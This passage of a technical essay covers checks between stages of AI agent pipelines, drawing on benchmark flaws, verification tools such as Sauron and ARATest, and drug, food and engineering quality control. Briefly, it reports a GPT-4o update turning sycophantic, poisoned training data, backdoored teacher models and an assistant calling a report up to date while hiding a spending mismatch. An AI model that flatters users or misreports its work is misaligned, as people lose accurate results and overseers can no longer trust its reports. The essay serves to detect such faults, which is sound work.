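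A test that is too lenient may accept a repair that handles the case in the bug report but fails on others. An audit that starts from problems that models fail will find few of these tests, because they are more likely to belong to problems that models appear to solve.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems or their solutions during training. An overly strict test can then reward memory over programming skill, because a model that remembers the original repair may use the unmentioned function name and pass, while a model that works out its own correct solution fails.

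In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July it had judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of these tasks are broken, a model that failed every broken task could score at most 70%, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. It may have met hidden requirements by chance, memorized solutions or benefited from lenient tests, but the score alone does not show which of these happened.

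Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. A wrong reference answer lowers a model's score if the model solves the problem correctly, and raises it if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, because a difference may come from changes to the problems rather than the models.

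### What each case would have needed

In most of these cases, adding similar questions to the final evaluation would have done little to reveal the defect. Each defect needed a check suited to the stage where it entered.

| Defect | Check that could have found it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | Screening of the whole dataset before training, with a record of where each document came from |
| Traits in generated data | A record of which model wrote the data and how its developers had trained and instructed it, with tests of that model |
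| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A sycophancy test on the combined update, using a measure other than user approval |
| Anthropic's serving faults | Continuous tests after release on the servers that answer users, and a way to link complaints to recent changes |
| Faulty benchmark tests | Expert review of a random sample of problems, including those that models pass |

Generated data is probably the hardest case, because the text may contain no recognisable sign of the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that several existing methods for detecting or reducing trait transfer require someone to know which trait to look for. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where the data came from and testing the model that produced it. In the owl experiment, anyone who could read the teacher's instructions would have known about its preference without analysing the numbers.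 Testing the teacher would also have worked there, but it could fail if the teacher had a backdoor and the tester did not know the trigger. The tester would then need to examine the teacher's own training data.

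## Placing checks between stages

To design checks between stages, a developer lists what each handoff must preserve, keeps the records needed to verify it, and compares facts with their sources while that is still possible. The developer also decides what happens when a check flags a problem, and plants known defects to measure how many each check catches.

### What each handoff must preserve

In the worked example, the calculation stage needs each revenue figure from the extraction stage along with its period and currency. If the period or currency is missing, an accurate figure can still produce a wrong growth rate.

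| Handoff | What must arrive intact | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction to calculation | Each figure with its company, line item, period, currency, unit and place in the filing | Compare the figure with the cited line of the filing |
| Calculation to writing | Each result with its formula and inputs, and a note of any missing data | Recompute the result from the inputs |
| Writing to final review | Each claim with a link to the result or filing that supports it | Compare every number and stated cause with its support |

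The list should also cover material that might go missing. If the extraction stage records how many filings it received and how many it read, a program can detect a skipped filing by comparing the two numbers.

Linking claims to their sources also exposes claims that have no source. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the Writer attributed higher costs to supply chain disruptions, although neither the extracted figure nor the calculation contained that explanation. A check that required a source for every stated cause would have flagged the sentence even if the cost figure had been right.

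The trace helps developers find where defects enter. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, Andrew Ng, who teaches AI development at DeepLearning.AI, describes a simple way to use it. His example is an agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks the best sources and writes a report. To find the step that most often falls short, a developer collects some weak reports, reads the output of every step, and counts how often each one did worse than a person would have. A handful of traces is enough to start. If every step looks good but the reports are still poor, the developer may have divided the task badly.

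### Comparing facts with their sources

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a program from the AI data company Scale AI that checks an agent's work after the agent finishes. The same method could be used at a handoff between stages. A language model searches the agent's files and trace and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its supporting evidence. Sauron then tries to retrieve that evidence and rejects the claim if it can't. Ordinary code compares exact values, while claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that is given only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron lists the evidence behind each verdict.

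In one example, a user asked an assistant to track a month's spending and update a savings report. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48. In a short final message, the assistant said the report was up to date, and nothing in the message revealed the mismatch.

Human graders had judged 100 such tasks against 2,586 criteria. Sauron, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved an F1 of 0.96 in identifying the criteria that the agent had failed. A judge using the same model but reading only the agent's final response scored 0.65. Sauron's own developers made the comparison, using Scale AI's internal tasks, but the gap is large and agrees with the earlier finding that auditors do much better with the trace.

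Ordinary programs can check claims more accurately than language models when the claims are precise enough. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, which turns a research claim such as "method A beats method B on these four datasets" into a relation that a program can test against the paper's tables. ARATest caught all 553 faults that the researchers planted in tables and raised no false alarms on 19 sound ones. Two language-model judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319 of the faults and took nine to ten times as long per check.

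However, only 54 of the study's 243 claims could be faithfully expressed in this form and linked to evidence. The researchers had also designed the available relations around those same claims, so coverage of new papers could be lower. A pipeline that relies on such checks needs another method for the remaining claims, and its developers should report the share each method covers.

A check also has to happen before the next stage uses the material. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in the tools of customer-service agents. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it had not, and the agent could discover this by looking up the reservation. In 44 runs, agents relied on false information and contradicting evidence eventually appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and afterwards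 in 27. A pipeline should therefore require the lookup before it continues, because giving an agent access to the truth is not enough.

Checks between stages are most important before irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out that analysing the trace after a task ends cannot prevent harm during the task.

### A test of where to place checks

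Singh and Pawar tested the placement of checks by running their pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same 346 planted errors under three conditions: no check, a check on the final report, and a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a program that compared figures with reference values and accepted differences of up to 2%. At a handoff, it marked wrong figures and gave the next agent the values to use instead.

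| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment changed both where the check happened and whether anything followed a flag. The checks at handoffs passed corrections on, but the end check could only flag errors because no agent came after it to correct them. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of timing, although they conclude that timing made the difference because the tools were the same in both places. An end check that cannot alter the report cannot reduce the number of surviving errors, so the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is probably chance variation between runs.

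A fairer test would return the finished report to the Writer with the same corrections. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, a similar program caught 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, so an end check might have repaired many of them. Early checks would probably still have an advantage, because correcting a cost figure before the calculation also corrects the growth rate and the explanation based on it. After the report is finished, someone has to find and change all three. The size of this advantage is unknown.

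The checks may also have had unusually good reference data. If they used the same data as the matcher in the first experiment, which had the correct answers and the Researcher's original output, a check could catch an error just by detecting a changed number. A company processing new filings would have no answer key, so it would have to find the right line in each filing. Mistakes in that search would lower the catch rate or raise the false-alarm rate.

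The check after the Researcher flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together flagged 76.9%. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend investing in the earliest check. But 70.2% of the wrong values were still in the text after the Analyst's stage, compared with 92.2% without checks. The larger drop, to 24.6%, came at the Writer's stage, after another check. The Analyst may have repeated some wrong figures alongside their corrections. No condition used only the earliest check, so the experiment does not show how many errors would have survived with that check alone.

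The check after the Writer flagged only 10.7% of the planted errors, which Singh and Pawar interpret as evidence that nearly 90% are unrecoverable by then. But three quarters of the wrong values had already disappeared from the text, and the check flagged roughly 43% of those that remained. All the errors also entered right after the Researcher's stage, so the test provides no evidence about mistakes that the Analyst or the Writer might introduce, which only a later check could catch.

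The fall in quality from 4.44 to 3.93 is also hard to interpret. Reports with an end check scored 4.44, compared with 4.16 for reports without checks, even though the end check changed nothing, so much of the gap may be noise. Compared with no check, the fall was 0.23. The score also measured only each report's internal consistency, not whether its figures were true. Singh and Pawar attribute the fall mainly to gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it.

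### Repair, rerun or stop

A flag improves the result only if a later step acts on it. When a check finds the correct value in the source, the simplest repair is to have a program copy that value directly into the data. Singh and Pawar's checks instead left notes for the next agent, which did not always follow them.

Repairs can also introduce defects, so they need their own checks. *EDGE* (2026) studies how errors spread between agents. It uses a language model to write each repair, then applies separate rule-based checks. Only repairs that pass count towards the results.

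When there is no correct value to check an answer against, a pipeline may ask a model to reconsider its answer. Nilayam and colleagues tested how well this works on arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In some tests, three copies of a model debated for five rounds, and in others a single model reviewed its own answer once. The models, all now old, were the very small Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and both GPT-4.1 and its smallest version.

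A program compared each answer with the previous one and counted any difference as a revision. These revisions included slips the model made while redoing the calculation and answers it had only written differently. The share of revised answers that were wrong ranged from 53%, for Gemini debating science questions, to 94%, for Llama debating arithmetic problems.

Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so these percentages do not mean that revision usually lowered accuracy. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's revised answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over the debate. Across eight combinations of model and test, the effect of debate on accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.0 percentage points to a gain of 8.5.

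Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of revisions replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but that figure conflicts with some of their other results. In Llama's debates, about 27 of the 426 revisions produced a correct answer. If no more than eight had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, as the 2% figure implies, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 42% to 33%. A developer who adds a revision stage should therefore count both the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it replaces with wrong ones.

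Rerunning a stage can help if the defect arose by chance. But if a confusing table led the model to copy the wrong column, the model will probably copy it again. The rerun should start from the original filing, without the failed attempt in the prompt, because models tend to repeat errors that appear there.

Sometimes the pipeline should stop because the evidence is inadequate, and a format check can miss this. In Rahman's experiment on evidence-state reliability (whether a stage's evidence is complete and consistent enough for its task), 51% of the decision stage's outputs had the required format when the evidence was clean, and all of these counted as successes. When compression had removed details from the evidence, 85% had the required format, but none succeeded.

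The audit stage detected the damage, but the escalation stage recovered none of the cases. Recovery may require information that a later stage lacks, so a pipeline needs a way to retrieve that information or send the case to a person.

An output counted as successful only if it had the required format and the model itself marked it as valid, so the zero success rate may include cases where the model correctly rejected inadequate evidence. None of the correctly formatted outputs from damaged evidence was marked valid, so a program that checked this mark as well as the format could have stopped them all. The model, GLM-5.2, often failed to produce the required format even on clean evidence, so other pipelines may behave differently.

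*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a general rule for stopping. Rejected work returns only to the level of the task where the fault arose, and each level has a fixed number of retries. When a level's retries run out, the system gives no answer and reports which level failed. Accepted results stay in a ledger with pointers to their evidence, so one failure does not discard the rest of the work. The pilot study tested only part of this design, in 47 runs on five questions with a small model, so it is weak evidence that the full design would work.

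A check may also be inconclusive. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes risk, uses a model to judge whether medical guidelines support a claim. In a test, this check missed four of 20 unsupported claims, three of them because the program treated the model's "uncertain" result as a pass. Sauron instead counts any criterion it cannot settle as failed, which produces more false alarms but lets fewer errors through.

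### Measuring a check with planted defects

To measure a check, a tester takes items that someone has confirmed to be sound, copies each one and plants one known defect in the copy. The tester then runs the check on both versions. The share of copies it flags is the catch rate, and the share of originals it flags is the false-alarm rate. Sanayei and colleagues used 637 such pairs, covering 13 kinds of defect, and report that Sauron flagged 97% of the defective copies and 2% of the originals.

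A perfect score on a small test can establish little. DIASENTINEL's rule-based checks caught all 12 planted errors and flagged none of 12 clean reports. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the catch rate is above about 78% and the false-alarm rate below about 22%. Each of the four checks faced just three errors, so the results show only that an individual check's catch rate is above about 37%. Showing at the same confidence that a check catches at least 95% of a certain kind of defect takes 59 planted defects with no misses. According to the paper, its synthetic cases also do not establish reliability in clinical use.

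The choice of defects matters as much as their number. A program can catch a missing field more easily than a believable figure from the wrong year. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore plants wrong values in the correct format and compares each run with a clean run of the same task, which also shows how much harm the defect does. Traces of real failures are a good source of realistic defects. A tester should plant some at every stage and report the catch rate for each kind.

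The sound cases used to test a check need as much care as the faulty ones, because a check tested only on ordinary sound cases may have a much higher false-alarm rate in real use. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) tested whether an agent could distinguish faulty checking programs from unusual data. Its 15 control batches included sound data that looked suspicious, such as structures that genuinely lack hydrogen atoms.

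Testers should also trace each planted defect to the final report and count how many the pipeline corrected. In Singh and Pawar's test, the checks flagged 76.9% of the errors, but the pipeline corrected only 54.0%. Some of those corrections would have happened anyway, since the pipeline corrected 26.6% of the errors without any checks.

### The worked example with stage checks

Suppose a check after extraction in the worked example catches and repairs 75% of that stage's defects, while the other stages and the final reviewer perform as before. The defect rate from extraction falls from 5% to 1.25%, and the probability of a sound report rises to 0.9875 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 89.1%.

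| Stage checks | Defective before final review | Defective after approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| After extraction | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| After all three stages | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Even a perfect check after extraction would leave 4.6% of approved reports defective, because the other two stages would still add defects. A check that caught 75% of extraction defects but repaired only half of those and let the other half through would leave 6.0% defective. The table also assumes the reviewer's catch rate stays at 60%. That rate could fall if the stage checks remove the defects she would have noticed.

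In this calculation, a check with a given catch rate reduces defects equally after any of the three stages. Extraction is a good place to start if its defects are more common, more harmful or easier to catch there. A copied figure is easiest to compare with the filing right after extraction.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

Reviewing false alarms can take more time than reviewing real defects. In 1,000 reports, the extraction check would receive about 950 sound extractions and 50 defective ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would flag 95 sound extractions and about 38 defective ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms. At a 2% rate, it would flag only 19 sound extractions. If a person spent ten minutes on each flag, the total review time would fall from about 22 hours to about 9.5.

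A check's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per figure or per report. If a check wrongly flags 1% of sound figures and each report contains 20 figures, about 18% of entirely sound reports will have at least one false alarm, assuming the false alarms are independent.

Checking methods differ widely in how much time and money they take. Singh and Pawar's program added about 0.9 seconds in total for all three checks, while each agent took three to five seconds. In *Sherlock*, however, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that having language models check one output could take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing it without a check. They used small models that are now old, and some of their methods involved several models or repeated answers.

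Sauron's checks with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3 per task. If a check at that price repaired 75% of the extraction defects in the worked example, each repair would cost about $80. That would be cheap for a report that supports a large loan but expensive for an internal summary that few people read.

When checking every stage is impractical, developers need to choose which ones to check. Ro and colleagues planted faults at each stage of more than 100 workflows and measured how much they lowered the accuracy of the final result. Faults at the last stage did the most harm, because no later stage could repair them, followed by faults at the first stage and then those in between. Stages that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. Their method therefore prioritizes checking the last stage, then the first, then those with the most inputs.

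This differs from Singh and Pawar's advice to skip the last check when resources are limited, but they measured how many first-stage errors each check caught, while Ro and colleagues measured how much harm a fault does at each stage. A developer needs both measurements to estimate the expected benefit of a check, which is the stage's defect rate multiplied by the share of defects the check catches, the share of those the pipeline repairs, and the harm each one would have caused. The developer can then rank the options by dividing each check's expected benefit by the resources it uses, including the time people spend on false alarms.

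Running a check at the same time as the next stage can reduce the delay. If the check fails, Sherlock discards the later work and restarts from the corrected output. Overlapping the two cut the time to a fully checked result by an average of 22% to 49% across three sets of tasks, although each restart wastes some computation. The method is suitable only if the next stage takes no irreversible action before the check finishes.

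## How medicines and food are assured step by step

Manufacturers of medicines and food also have to decide where in a process to place checks. Testing finished products can be slow, can destroy them and often misses rare defects, so both industries rely mainly on controlling each step of production and keeping records of how they did so.

The *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives three reasons why testing finished products is often not enough: some tests are not sensitive enough, some destroy the product, and some do not reveal every variation that affects safety. In one of its examples, a company's heart valves met every specification for materials and dimensions, but machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire frames, which later fractured in patients. Measuring more valves in the same way would not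 have revealed the problem.

### What a sterility test can find

To test a batch for sterility, a laboratory opens some of the units and tries to grow microbes from their contents. Suppose 1% of a batch of 10,000 bottles is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the test finds the contamination only 18% of the time. Otherwise the batch passes with about 100 contaminated bottles in it. To have a 95% chance of finding the contamination, the laboratory would have to open 299 bottles, and opened bottles can't be sold.

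| Share of batch contaminated | Chance that a sample of 20 includes a contaminated unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

These figures assume that microbes in a tested bottle always grow in the laboratory. Some do not grow in the prescribed culture media, according to FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010). FDA concludes that sterility tests typically detect only major errors that contaminate many units. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, states in *71 Sterility Tests* that a satisfactory result applies only to the sample examined.

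### The contaminated intravenous fluids of 1970 and 1971

An outbreak in US hospitals showed how much contamination could get past such tests. CDC's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971) describes 150 bloodstream infections and nine deaths in eight hospitals between October 1970 and March 1, 1971. All eight hospitals used intravenous fluids from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45% of those sold in the country. Later estimates put the total at 2,000 to 8,000 infections. In the hospitals that investigators studied, about 10% of infected patients died during the infection or soon afterwards.

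Abbott had been introducing a new liner for its bottle caps. The old liner contained natural rubber that happened to kill the two species of bacteria responsible for the outbreak, but the new liner did not kill them. Both species were common in the factories, where they grew in spilled sugar solution. As bottles cooled after steam sterilisation, they drew bacteria into their caps, where the bacteria survived. Opening a bottle, adding a drug and replacing the cap could then transfer the bacteria to the fluid.

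The defect was hard to find by testing the fluid. CDC's first samples from intact bottles were negative, although 12 of 212 caps carried one of the two species. CDC eventually found the outbreak strains in the fluid of 13 of 1,825 bottles (0.7%). At that rate, a sample of 20 bottles would include a contaminated one only 13% of the time. The official two-step sampling scheme was even weaker and would have missed 98% of batches in which 1% of the bottles were contaminated.

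Investigators found the cause by comparing patients across hospitals. The same two unusual species of bacteria had appeared in several places. Mackel, Maki and colleagues (1975) reported in *Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products* that every affected patient had fallen ill while receiving Abbott's products. The FDA recalled the fluids on March 22, 1971. None of the 405 patients reported by the end of that month had fallen ill after the recall.

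To win compensation, patients later had to show that a particular batch was contaminated and that they had received fluid from it. This was difficult because hospitals had often not recorded batch numbers.

A similar problem had occurred in Britain. BioPharm International's *Understanding Validation and Technical Transfer, Part I* (2018) attributes five deaths between 1966 and 1972 to fluids from Evans Medical, whose steam sterilisers had not worked properly. After the American outbreak and factory inspections, the FDA proposed detailed manufacturing rules for such fluids in 1976. It never finalised them, but its general manufacturing rules of 1978 required companies to validate their sterilisation processes.

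### Process validation in three stages

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) extends this approach to the whole life of a manufacturing process. FDA defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from design through commercial production, to establish that a process can consistently deliver a good product. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers to validate their processes.

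| Stage | What the manufacturer must establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | Which materials and settings affect the product, and how to control them | Experiments, risk analysis and documented reasons for each control |
| Process qualification | That the real factory can make the product reproducibly | Equipment tests, then commercial-scale batches made under a written plan |
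| Continued process verification | That the process stays under control | Routine data on materials, production steps and finished products, with statistical analysis of trends |

During design, engineers vary several inputs together because the effect of one may depend on another. For example, a mixing time that works for a coarse powder might leave a fine one unevenly mixed. The results help engineers set limits for materials, equipment and intermediate products. Most of these experiments are small-scale, so engineers must also consider how well they represent factory production. FDA acknowledges that the full range of variation in commercial production is usually unknown at this stage.

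During qualification, the manufacturer first tests the equipment under loads like those of routine production, including stoppages and restarts. The usual staff then make commercial-scale batches by the normal procedures, and the manufacturer takes more samples than it would in routine production. A plan written before the work begins sets out the tests, sampling, statistical methods and criteria for success. The manufacturer may exclude data only for a documented scientific reason. With rare exceptions, it cannot sell the product until it has completed this stage successfully.

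FDA's *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues* (1994), a guide for inspectors, called for at least three batches to demonstrate consistency. Three successes alone are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a process that fails in up to 63% of batches. The 2011 guidance calls for enough samples to give statistical confidence both within and between batches, and doesn't fix the number of batches. A manufacturer can also use experiments from the design stage to explain why the process should keep working.

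In the third stage, the manufacturer continues the extra sampling until it has enough data to estimate normal variation, then adjusts how much it samples. Staff look for trends as well as individual failures. If a tablet must contain between 95 and 105 milligrams of a drug, successive batches averaging 100, 99, 98 and 97 all pass, but the steady decline suggests something may be changing in the process. Complaints, reports of side effects and observations from production workers can also reveal problems. A proposed change to the process may require new design and qualification work.

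### Releasing a sterile product on its process records

Parametric release means releasing a batch based on records showing that sterilisation met its validated limits, rather than on a sterility test of finished units. The FDA has accepted it since 1985 for medicines sterilised with moist heat in their final containers.

The method works because heat kills microbes at a rate that laboratories can measure. Suppose a bottle starts with 100 microbes and each minute at the sterilising temperature kills 90% of those still alive. After eight minutes, the expected number of survivors is 100 × 0.1⁸, or one per million bottles. Testing finished bottles could not realistically establish a rate that low.

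The calculation is only as good as its assumptions. Every bottle must receive enough heat, the microbes must not be more numerous or heat-resistant than expected, and nothing may contaminate the bottles afterwards. Several of FDA's conditions address these assumptions:

- The manufacturer has to validate the sterilisation cycle, set limits for its critical measurements and keep to loading patterns within the validated range.
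- It has to monitor microbes on the product and its components before sterilisation.
- Each load must include a monitor, such as a strip of heat-resistant spores, that shows whether the load was exposed to the process.
- The risk assessment has to cover the container and its seal as well as the steriliser.

The last condition would have been essential at Abbott. The bacteria entered the caps during cooling, so the temperature records could have been perfect.

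A company needs FDA approval before it switches to parametric release. If a load does not meet the limits, the company has to reject it unless an approved procedure allows reprocessing. It may not use a passed sterility test to overrule the failure because, by the arithmetic above, 20 clean bottles would be very weak evidence against a record of insufficient heating.

### Hazard analysis and critical control points

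Food manufacturers use a related method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The Pillsbury Company developed it with NASA and the US Army's Natick laboratories in the 1960s to make food for astronauts. Food poisoning in space could have endangered a mission, but testing enough finished food to rule it out would have used up much of each batch. So Pillsbury looked for points in production where it could prevent or remove hazards. It presented the method publicly in 1971.

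Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, has adopted the seven principles of HACCP. Milk pasteurisation illustrates all of them. In the common continuous process, milk flows through a heater and then a holding tube, where it stays hot for a set time.

| Principle | Application to milk |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the hazards | Raw milk may contain harmful bacteria such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria* |
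| 2. Identify the critical control points | Pasteurisation is the step that kills these bacteria |
| 3. Set critical limits | At least 72°C for at least 15 seconds |
| 4. Monitor each control point | A sensor measures the milk's temperature as it leaves the holding tube, and a recorder stores the readings. The tube's length and the maximum flow rate ensure the holding time |
| 5. Take corrective action | A valve sends underheated milk back for reheating. Staff find the cause and hold any milk that may have passed through underheated |
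| 6. Verify that the system works | Staff check the sensor against an accurate thermometer, test the valve and flow rate, and review the temperature records. A laboratory tests the milk for phosphatase |
| 7. Keep records | The dairy stores temperatures, corrective actions, equipment checks and test results |

Temperature is better for immediate control than a bacterial culture, which can take days. However, the critical limit has to be right. Monitoring can confirm that the milk reached 72°C, but only separate experiments can show that 15 seconds at this temperature kills enough bacteria.

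Phosphatase is an enzyme in raw milk that survives slightly more heat than the main disease-causing bacteria. If testing shows that much of it remains after pasteurisation, the milk may have been underheated or mixed with raw milk. The test is therefore a check on the temperature record. It does not detect bacteria that enter later from a dirty filling machine, so the dairy also needs controls for cleaning and packaging.

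### How stepwise control fails

These methods can fail when the analysis leaves out a hazard. In 2010, three newborns at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, died after receiving contaminated nutrient infusions. *Lesser-known or hidden reservoirs of infection and implications for adequate prevention strategies* reports that the hospital pharmacy had followed good manufacturing practice meticulously. Investigators found the same bacteria in a purchased amino acid solution but not on the staff or in the cleanroom. They traced the contamination to a hairline crack in the supplier's glass bottle and concluded that it had happened weeks or months earlier, so careful mixing at the pharmacy could not have prevented it.

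A manufacturer may also measure the wrong thing. In another example from FDA's 1987 guideline, a company made a skin medicine with purified water and relied on its purifier's indicator to show when the equipment needed cleaning. The indicator measured electrical conductivity, which reflects dissolved salts. Microbes can build up in such equipment without changing that reading much, and the medicine became contaminated with a harmful microorganism.

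Records can be false, so in its 1994 guide, FDA tells inspectors to compare summary reports with the original laboratory data. The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products that caused a *Salmonella* outbreak in 2008 and 2009, with more than 700 reported illnesses and nine deaths. US prosecutors showed that company officials had sent customers certificates declaring products free of *Salmonella* when tests had found it or nobody had tested the products. A customer who checked only that each delivery had a certificate would not have noticed the problem. Accurate records also offer little protection if nobody reads them in time to act.

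Companies can also complete the paperwork without understanding the process. The FDA has issued warnings over validation reports that omitted problems seen during the study, and over products that companies released after failing to show that the process was robust. BioPharm International recommends spending about 80% of the effort on thinking and planning and 20% on carrying out the study, but says companies often do the reverse. The resulting reports do little to show that a process works.

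The effect of the reforms after the Abbott outbreak is difficult to measure. CDC wrote in a 1997 note that the United States had since had no large nationwide outbreak from intravenous fluids contaminated during manufacture. However, hospitals had also improved infection monitoring, and regulators had strengthened product testing requirements, so process validation alone cannot explain the result. Other injections still caused serious outbreaks. According to *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products*, fungal meningitis affected 751 patients in 2012 and 2013 and killed 64 of them. Investigators traced it to the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy that prepared medicines outside the normal approval process for manufactured drugs.

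### What end tests still contribute

Tests of the finished product can catch problems that nobody expected. In Mainz, the pharmacy prepared reference samples each day and sent them for bacterial testing. The laboratory found bacteria the night after preparation, and the hospital immediately stopped using the infusions. The result came too late for the babies who had already received them.

End tests are good at finding widespread contamination, such as when 10% of a batch is affected. The FDA's 1987 guideline says that end testing still plays a major role for almost all products.

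An end test is more useful when staff record more than a pass or fail. At the time of the Abbott outbreak, the sampling rules did not require laboratories to identify the microbes they found. CDC concluded that identifying them would probably have revealed the problem earlier, because finding the same unusual species in several samples would have suggested a common source.

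## Making sure that checks do not fail together

A dairy that tests its milk for phosphatase can detect underheating even if its temperature sensor is wrong. A second sensor might not help, because the same calibration mistake could make both read too high. When several checks or components fail for one shared reason, it is called common-cause failure.

Suppose we add a second final reviewer to the worked example, who also catches 60% of defective reports and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, the two together miss 16% of defective reports, and 3.2% of the reports they both approve are defective, down from 6.9% with one reviewer. If she catches only 20% of the defective reports that the first reviewer missed, that share falls only to 6.2%. Either way, the two reviewers reject 19% of sound reports, up from 10%.

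### The beta factor

The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, divides each check's misses into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that makes every check fail at once, and the rest occur independently. If each of *n* checks misses a share *m* of defects, the share that all of them miss is approximately

β*m* + [(1 − β)*m*]ⁿ.

Three independent checks that each miss 20% of defects would together miss 0.8%. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, that cause alone lets 2% of defects through. The independent misses add 0.18³, or about 0.6%, for a total of 2.6%.

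| Number of checks, each missing 20% | All miss, β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

With β at 10%, adding more checks cannot lower the total below 2%. Halving β to 5% would cut the three-check total to 1.7%, which is better than adding two more checks. The model is a simplification, because a real shared cause may disable two checks and leave the third working.

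In Singh and Pawar's test of where to place checks, the checks at the three handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Independent checks with these rates would together have flagged 89.4%, but these flagged only 76.9%. The first check missed 85 of the 346 errors, and the other two flagged only five of those 85. Independent checks would have flagged about 48.

All three checks used the same program and the same reference values. Singh and Pawar mention that the program could fail to match a number written in a different unit or format, which could make all three checks fail together. Some of the 85 errors may also have disappeared from the text before the later checks ran, so dependence between the checks may not explain the whole gap.

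### The Hubble mirror

In 1990, NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope with a main mirror that was too flat at the edge by about 2 micrometres, enough to blur the telescope's images. A NASA investigation board traced the fault to a measuring instrument called a reflective null corrector, in which one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of position. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the mirror until this instrument showed the right shape. The company then used the same instrument for the acceptance test, so the mirror passed.

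Two other instruments had shown signs of the error, but Perkin-Elmer's staff dismissed their readings because they considered the instruments less accurate than the reflective null corrector. The instruments were less accurate, yet they could still detect an error that large. An independent check is of little use if people dismiss its result whenever it contradicts the main one. The organisation needs to decide in advance who will investigate a disagreement and what must happen before work continues.

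OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because user ratings served both as a training reward and as evidence for release.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

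*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

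The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Yet eight of the 27 failed together on some inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the chance of seeing even one such input among a million would have been less than one in a trillion.

Voting still reduced failures, with groups of three programs failing on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the average rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed less than a twentieth as often as they did.

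Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used classroom programmers and a casual development process. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that requires diversity and isolates the teams from each other. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

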